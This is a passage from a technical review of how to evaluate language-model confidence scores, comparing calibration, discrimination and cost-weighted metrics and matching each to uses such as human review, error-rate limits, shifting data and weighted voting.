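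Wu and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with equal weights, with weights of $2t$ and with weights of $3t^2$. On each question set, the three models ranked in the same order under every weighting, though GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61. This is a fairly weak test of robustness, because under all three weightings the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

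Changing $n$ removes that penalty, and the order can then reverse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hand-graded TriviaQA questions, Estienne and colleagues report:

| Confidence method | $\text{ECUAS}_0$ | $\text{ECUAS}_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| True/false check | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Stated confidence | 0.503 | 0.113 |

The method that is best by a wide margin at $n=0$ is narrowly the worst at $n=1$. Most of the difference at $n=0$ comes from the few wrong answers in this test, especially the confidence attached to them. At $n=1$ the differences are small, and stated confidence ranks first partly because its error rate is slightly lower.

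Another of their results suggests that recalibrating the models can help show where such a reversal comes from. On CIFAR-10, the image classifier VGG19 was worse than the much smaller ResNet-20 at $n=0$ (0.312 against 0.237, on a scale where 1 is the cost of a system that only knows how common each class is) but better at $n=1$ (0.127 against 0.141). After recalibration, VGG19 was better at both settings (0.180 against 0.190 and 0.117 against 0.136), so the reversal had come from overconfidence that recalibration could remove.

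A result is more convincing when it holds under different weightings. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI agents have completed software and office tasks. Its method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, asks a language model how likely each one is, and multiplies the probabilities. The method had the best Brier score and BAS on all three of the paper's benchmarks, so its lead doesn't depend on how heavily an evaluator penalizes errors made with near-certainty. King and colleagues also tested a method that appeared well calibrated but separated successes from failures at close to chance level.

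### When some errors cost more than others

As described so far, these metrics all penalize two errors equally if the model was equally confident in both. But a wrong medication dose can do far more harm than a mistake in a practice algebra problem. *UtilityBench* gives each question $i$ its own loss $L_i$ for a wrong answer and shows that AURC cannot account for these differences.

AURC depends only on which ranks hold errors. If a model gives two wrong answers, one a minor error and the other a serious one, swapping their places in the ranking changes neither AURC nor excess-AURC. But if a user accepts only answers ranked above a cutoff that falls between the two, the swap changes which error they accept.

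AURC can even give the worse model a better score. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and differ only at ranks 3 and 8. The first model gets the question at rank 3 right and the one at rank 8 wrong, and the second does the reverse. An error on the question at rank 3 has a loss of 1, and an error on the question at rank 8 has a loss of 20, so the first model is worse. AURC and excess-AURC still give it a better score, because an error at rank 8 adds only 0.034 to AURC, compared with 0.143 at rank 3.

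*UtilityBench* proposes *UtilityAUC*, which averages the total payoff over all levels of coverage and rescales it so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. Like AUGRC's, its weights fall evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Replacing an error with a right answer gains $1+L_i$ points, multiplied by a weight of 0.075 at rank 3 and 0.025 at rank 8. The first model's right answer at rank 3 adds 0.075 × 2 = 0.15, and the second model's at rank 8 adds 0.025 × 21 = 0.525, so UtilityAUC favours the second model.

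The benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half requiring a refusal, for instance because essential information is missing. The costs of errors come from comparisons by language models, which picked the questions in each group of four where an error would have the most and the least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into costs from 0.07 to 104.7, with the median set at 2. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with judgements by 25 people. This is reasonable support for the order, but the median of 2 is a convention.

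The main experiment tested 20 models, with a prompt that told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. These are five of them:

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Refusals where required | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
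| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but the lowest UtilityAUC. This supports the claim that accuracy is a poor predictor of good decisions about when to answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of penalizing errors unequally, because the models' UtilityAUC ranking also matches how often they refused when they should have. Repeating the comparison with the same penalty for every error would separate the two effects.

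The main experiment also provides little evidence about confidence methods, because the only confidence score it used was 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, ranking responses by stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065 across five models, so stated confidence contained useful information beyond the decision to answer or refuse. Token probability also improved the ranking for the two models that allowed access to it, while agreement among five samples improved it very little or made it worse.

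UtilityAUC has its own adjustable price, the penalty $C_R$ for refusing an answerable question. For such a question, answering is the better choice when

$$p \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1+L_i}.$$

With $C_R=0$ this is Chow's rule, and at an error cost of 20 a model should answer only if its probability of being correct is at least 0.95. The benchmark's default of $C_R=2$ lowers that threshold to 0.86. At the median error cost of 2, the same default lowers it to 0, so a model that knows the question is answerable should always guess. The ranking of the 20 models changed little for $C_R$ between 0.5 and 4, noticeably at 8, and substantially from 16 upwards. Higher values favoured models that answer more often, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, over cautious ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

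## Choosing a metric for the use that confidence will have

Evaluators can often choose a metric based on how the confidence score will be used. If someone will read "80%" next to an answer, calibration error is relevant because about 80% of answers with that score should be correct. A discrimination metric is enough for software that sends the least confident fifth of its answers to an employee, since the software uses only the ranking of the scores.

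### A person reads a stated percentage

A reader who sees an answer marked 80% decides whether to rely on it or check it. Few readers can compare the number with thousands of others, so they tend to take it at face value. The number should therefore be calibrated, and ECE is the first metric to report. The evaluator should compute ECE from the numbers the reader sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, and users see only the text.

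ECE alone would mislead if the model showed almost the same percentage every time, so AUROC should be reported with it. Li and Steyvers studied how much discrimination matters when a person can overrule an AI assistant. In their model, the person's own answer is right with probability $h$. The person knows how often the assistant is right at each confidence level, and follows the assistant whenever that rate is at least $h$.

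Suppose the assistant has accuracy $a$, the person has accuracy $h$, and the assistant's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The person then follows every right answer and uses their own judgement on the rest, which gives a final accuracy of $a + (1-a)h$. If $a$ and $h$ are both 0.55, this is about 0.80. If the confidence were uninformative, the person could only follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall, so the assistant would need an accuracy of about 0.80 to be as helpful.

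A less accurate assistant with better discrimination can therefore help more, provided the person is often right when the assistant is wrong. In Li and Steyvers's limiting case, a person who is right only 1% of the time should always follow the assistant, so only the assistant's accuracy matters.

For imperfect discrimination, they assume that the log-odds of the assistant's confidence follow two normal distributions with equal spread, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. With $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, the final accuracy is

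$$h\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\text{logit}(h)-\text{logit}(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}.$$

Here $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the assistant's right answers that the person overrules, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers.

They also ran an experiment with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and named the most common of four colours. Each person answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five artificial assistants, and could then revise. The predictions below come from the formula with $h = 0.55$, the participants' average accuracy before advice:

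| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Predicted final accuracy | Measured final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The assistant with 55% accuracy was wrong more often than the first three but helped people significantly more. It tied with the fourth, but its group had started from a slightly higher accuracy (57% against 53%).

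Participants learned the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could work out what the assistant's percentages meant. Someone who asks a chatbot a single medical question gets no such feedback and depends more on calibration. Steyvers and Peters add that superficial features, such as answer length, may sway non-experts. To find out whether displayed confidence helps people, a developer should test it with them.

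### A fixed share of answers goes to human review

Suppose employees can check 20% of a system's answers, and the system sends them the fifth it is least confident in. All that matters about the scores is which answers they rank in that fifth. The first metric to report is therefore *risk at fixed coverage*, which here is the selective risk (the error rate among released answers) when the system releases its most confident 80%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and this risk is 5%, the system releases 40 errors and sends the other 60 to employees.

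ECE and the Brier score can both mislead when confidence is used to choose which answers to review. Both favour Flat over Separating, even though choosing by Flat's confidence would amount to choosing at random. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) therefore evaluates usefulness for review separately, without assuming that a lower Brier score means better selection.

AUROC and AURC can mislead too, because they average over coverages the system will never use. If the number of available employees varies, evaluating over a range of coverages may be more informative than evaluating at one. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant part of the curve.

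Tied scores can make the planned share impossible to reach with a threshold. With Qwen3-32B's stated confidence on SST-2, for example, no threshold rejects 30% of the answers, so a team that can review that many would have to split a tied group at random. The evaluation should split ties the same way the system will.

The reviewer can also be another model. Li and Steyvers suggest that a small language model could answer first and pass uncertain questions to a larger, slower one. The evaluator should then also measure the larger model's accuracy on the questions it receives, since these may be harder than average.

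### As many answers as possible under a maximum error rate

A company might tolerate 5% wrong answers and want to automate as many answers as that limit allows. The right metric is then *coverage at a target error rate*, the largest share of questions the system can answer within the limit. Coverage depends on accuracy and ranking. Jaeger and colleagues note that an evaluator can find the threshold on labelled validation data without calibrated scores.

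Setting a confidence threshold by assuming that the scores match actual accuracy is risky. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. A company that took 80% agreement to mean a 20% error rate would have seen more than twice as many errors as it expected.

A threshold that just meets the limit on held-out answers may also exceed it on new ones, as Jürgens and colleagues warn, because the held-out sample may have been lucky. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, allow for this by using an upper bound on the error rate. They count the accepted answers and the errors among them at a given threshold. They then find the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur with a probability of at least 5%. This is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson bound*:

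| Accepted held-out answers | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |

Only the last case supports a 5% limit. Even without a single error, it takes at least 59 accepted answers to support that limit.

Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Jürgens and colleagues use an algorithm that tightens the bounds to compensate. *COIN* instead accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. If this rule were applied literally, no threshold could satisfy it, because the strictest ones accept too few answers to pass, so an implementation has to start from a threshold that accepts enough.

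*COIN* reports the share of right answers that the system retains. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this share was 85% at an error limit of 15% and 100% at a limit of 19%. The second figure is little help in judging the confidence scores, because the measured error rate stayed at 16.5% for every limit from 19% to 23%, which suggests that the model could answer every question and still meet the limit. To be useful, the limit has to be lower than the model's overall error rate.

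Coverage at a target error rate can also expose a problem that recalibration hides. In Grimbly's study, Platt scaling sharply lowered ECE on the African languages but barely changed how many questions the models could answer at the English error rate.

### One threshold for new prompts and new data

Developers often set a threshold once and keep it while the prompts and the users' questions change, so the scores need to keep the same meaning. The first results to report are the coverage and selective risk at the old threshold on the new data. A new risk-coverage curve would be misleading, because each of its points may correspond to a different threshold than before.

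AUROC can stay the same when a shift in confidence scores changes which answers a fixed threshold accepts. If a new prompt halved all of Separating's scores, its AUROC would still be 1, but a threshold of 0.95 would no longer accept anything. Kim and Kang found such shifts when they changed the prompt in front of a fixed set of answers. A developer can often notice such a shift without labels, because coverage suddenly rises or falls.

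Harder questions are more difficult to notice. In the earlier example with calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.5, harder questions lowered accuracy at the higher score to 70%. A threshold of 0.9 would still accept half of the answers, but the error rate among them would rise from 10% to 30%, while AUROC would barely fall. The developer needs labels for some of the new answers to discover this.

Guarantees based on the old data can fail when the data change. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for an image classifier to keep the error rate among accepted images below 15% with high probability. The thresholds worked on new images of the same kind but began to fail on corrupted ones. A low ECE on the old images would not have guaranteed a low error rate on the corrupted ones either.

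### Costs that differ from case to case

Mistakes are sometimes more serious on some questions than on others. Chow's rule then gives each question its own threshold, which rises with the seriousness of a mistake. A company can tune a threshold for one level of seriousness, but it would need a lot of labelled data to do this for every level. Using scores that work as probabilities is easier.

The first metric to report is the average payoff when the system makes its decisions with the actual costs. If the costs are unknown, the evaluator can average over a range of them, as BAS and ECUAS do. AUROC and AURC would be misleading here because they depend only on how the scores are ranked, while the decision thresholds apply to the scores' values.

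A model can have a good overall ECE and still be miscalibrated on the questions where errors matter most. Suppose half of the questions are about medication doses and half are general, and the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. It gets 75% of the dose questions right and 95% of the general ones, so overall accuracy is 85% and ECE is 0. Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses 4 points on a dose question and 1 point on a general one. The system should then answer only when its confidence is above 0.8 on dose questions and 0.5 on general ones. Since 0.85 is above both thresholds, it answers everything and averages 0.75 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 points on the dose questions, where it should have abstained. Evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for questions with low and high error penalties.

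### Several candidate answers to one question

A model can often improve its accuracy by generating several responses to a question and choosing among them. *Self-consistency* samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to confident responses. If three responses give 12 with a weight of 0.15 each and two give 14 with a weight of 0.275 each, the method chooses 14 because its total weight is 0.55, against 0.45 for 12.

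For this use, the score has to separate right from wrong responses to the same question. A score that only reflects how hard the question is wouldn't change any vote, however good its ECE and AUROC. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore propose *within-question discrimination* (WQD). It takes all pairs of a right and a wrong response to the same question, and counts how often the right one has the higher score:

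$$\text{WQD} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right response scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs within questions}}$$

One study tested four confidence methods with nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. It measured usefulness as the number of responses an unweighted vote needs to match the accuracy of a weighted vote over ten responses. It computed ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling.

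| Confidence method | ECE | Brier score | WQD | Saving in responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| True/false check | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated method saved the fewest responses. With the true/false check, ten weighted responses were as accurate on average as 18.6 unweighted ones, a 46% reduction. WQD ranked the four methods in the same order as their savings, while ECE and the Brier score did not. However, only four methods were compared, and the middle two had almost equal savings.

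WQD ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but that size affects a weighted vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues adjusted the gaps with one temperature for each model and method, fitted on a tenth of the data. Without this step, the saving from the true/false check fell from 46% to 32%. An evaluator should therefore report WQD first to compare confidence methods, and then the accuracy of the final vote.

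Two details of WQD can affect comparisons. As printed, its definition gives no credit for ties, which would penalise coarse scores, so counting each tie as half is safer. WQD also pools the pairs from all questions. With 30 responses per question, a question with 15 right responses contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 right responses contributes only 29 pairs, so questions the model gets right about half of the time dominate the result.

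### Uses and metrics compared

| Use | What the score needs | Report first | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads a percentage | Values that match accuracy, and some variation | ECE of the displayed numbers, with AUROC | ECE of token probabilities the reader never sees |
| A fixed share goes to review | A good order around the cut | Risk at fixed coverage | ECE, the Brier score, areas over all coverages |
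| Maximum error rate | A good order among the answers released | Coverage at the target error rate | A threshold chosen on the test data, or a limit above the overall error rate |
| Threshold reused on new data | Values that keep their meaning | Risk and coverage at the old threshold | AUROC or a redrawn curve |
| Costs that vary by case | Values that work as probabilities at every threshold | Average payoff with the actual costs | AUROC, AURC, ECE over all cases together |
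| Choosing among candidates | A good order within each question | WQD, then accuracy of the final choice | ECE and AUROC across questions |

### The dispute over a default metric

A benchmark or leaderboard has many uses, and researchers disagree about which metric it should show. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score next to every benchmark result. They consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful for deployment. Their best reason is that people and software act on the confidence a model expresses. In a chain of AI agents, for instance, one agent can build on another's overconfident mistake, and AUROC would not show that all the scores were too high.

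Jaeger and colleagues have a good reply for any system whose operator sets a cut-off on labelled data, because the operator then uses only the order of the confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also rely on an example that supports the case for discrimination. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one that is less confident when it is wrong. They call this difference calibration, but the model they prefer has better discrimination. A model with the same accuracy that gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify errors.

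Traub and colleagues argue that including calibration makes a metric worse at evaluating selective prediction. The Brier score, for example, may reward a method for recalibration that doesn't change which answers the system releases at any coverage. Estienne and colleagues object that AURC ignores whether scores work as probabilities. Their objection is strong when users set their own thresholds based on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, but weak when an operator tunes the threshold. Traub and colleagues leave settings that need calibrated scores to future work, so the two groups are partly discussing different uses.

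Estienne and colleagues want a single score based on expected costs. They argue that separate metrics make it hard to choose between a system with better answers and one with better confidence scores. AURC combines the two but can fail to reflect serious overconfidence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on TriviaQA, stated confidence and sequence probability had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025), but their expected costs under $\text{ECUAS}_0$ were 0.462 and 0.272.

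However, this comparison also depends on how the costs are weighted. Under $\text{ECUAS}_1$, the same two methods scored 0.188 and 0.182, and with $n = 128$ stated confidence scored better (0.109 against 0.120). A combined score also doesn't show whether a bad result comes from a poor ranking or from values that recalibration could correct.

If a benchmark isn't meant for a particular use, it seems best to report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately, since readers can't recover them from a combined score. Someone choosing a system for a known task can give most weight to its error rate or expected loss under the conditions where they plan to use it.

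### A reporting procedure

The following procedure needs only a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer:

1. Store one answer to each question and have every confidence method score the same answers. Describe the prompt and the grading rule, and check the most confident errors by hand. Split the questions at random into a fitting set and a test set.
2. Report accuracy on the test set, along with the number of wrong answers. If there are only a few dozen, small differences between methods may well be due to chance.
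3. Report ECE on the test set before and after recalibration. Fit the recalibration map on the fitting set only, and describe the map and the bins.
4. Report AUROC with ties counted as half, and resample the questions to get a 95% interval.
5. Plot the full risk-coverage curve next to the curves for a perfect and a random ranking of the same answers. Mark the coverages that a threshold can actually reach.
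6. Choose one operating point for the intended use before looking at the test results, such as 80% coverage or a 5% error limit. Set the threshold on the fitting set and apply it unchanged to the test set. Report coverage, selective risk and an upper bound on that risk.

ECE and AUROC are most informative together. If ECE drops sharply after recalibration and AUROC is high, the method ranks answers well and only its confidence values needed adjusting. If ECE is low before recalibration but AUROC is near 0.5, the scores may describe average accuracy well but can't help anyone decide which answers to check. If ECE stays high after recalibration, the recalibration function was probably too simple or the data used to fit it too limited in size.

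If a threshold will stay in place, the evaluator should also repeat step 6 with new prompts or data, without adjusting the threshold. If a system will choose among candidate answers, the evaluator should also store several responses to each question and report WQD.
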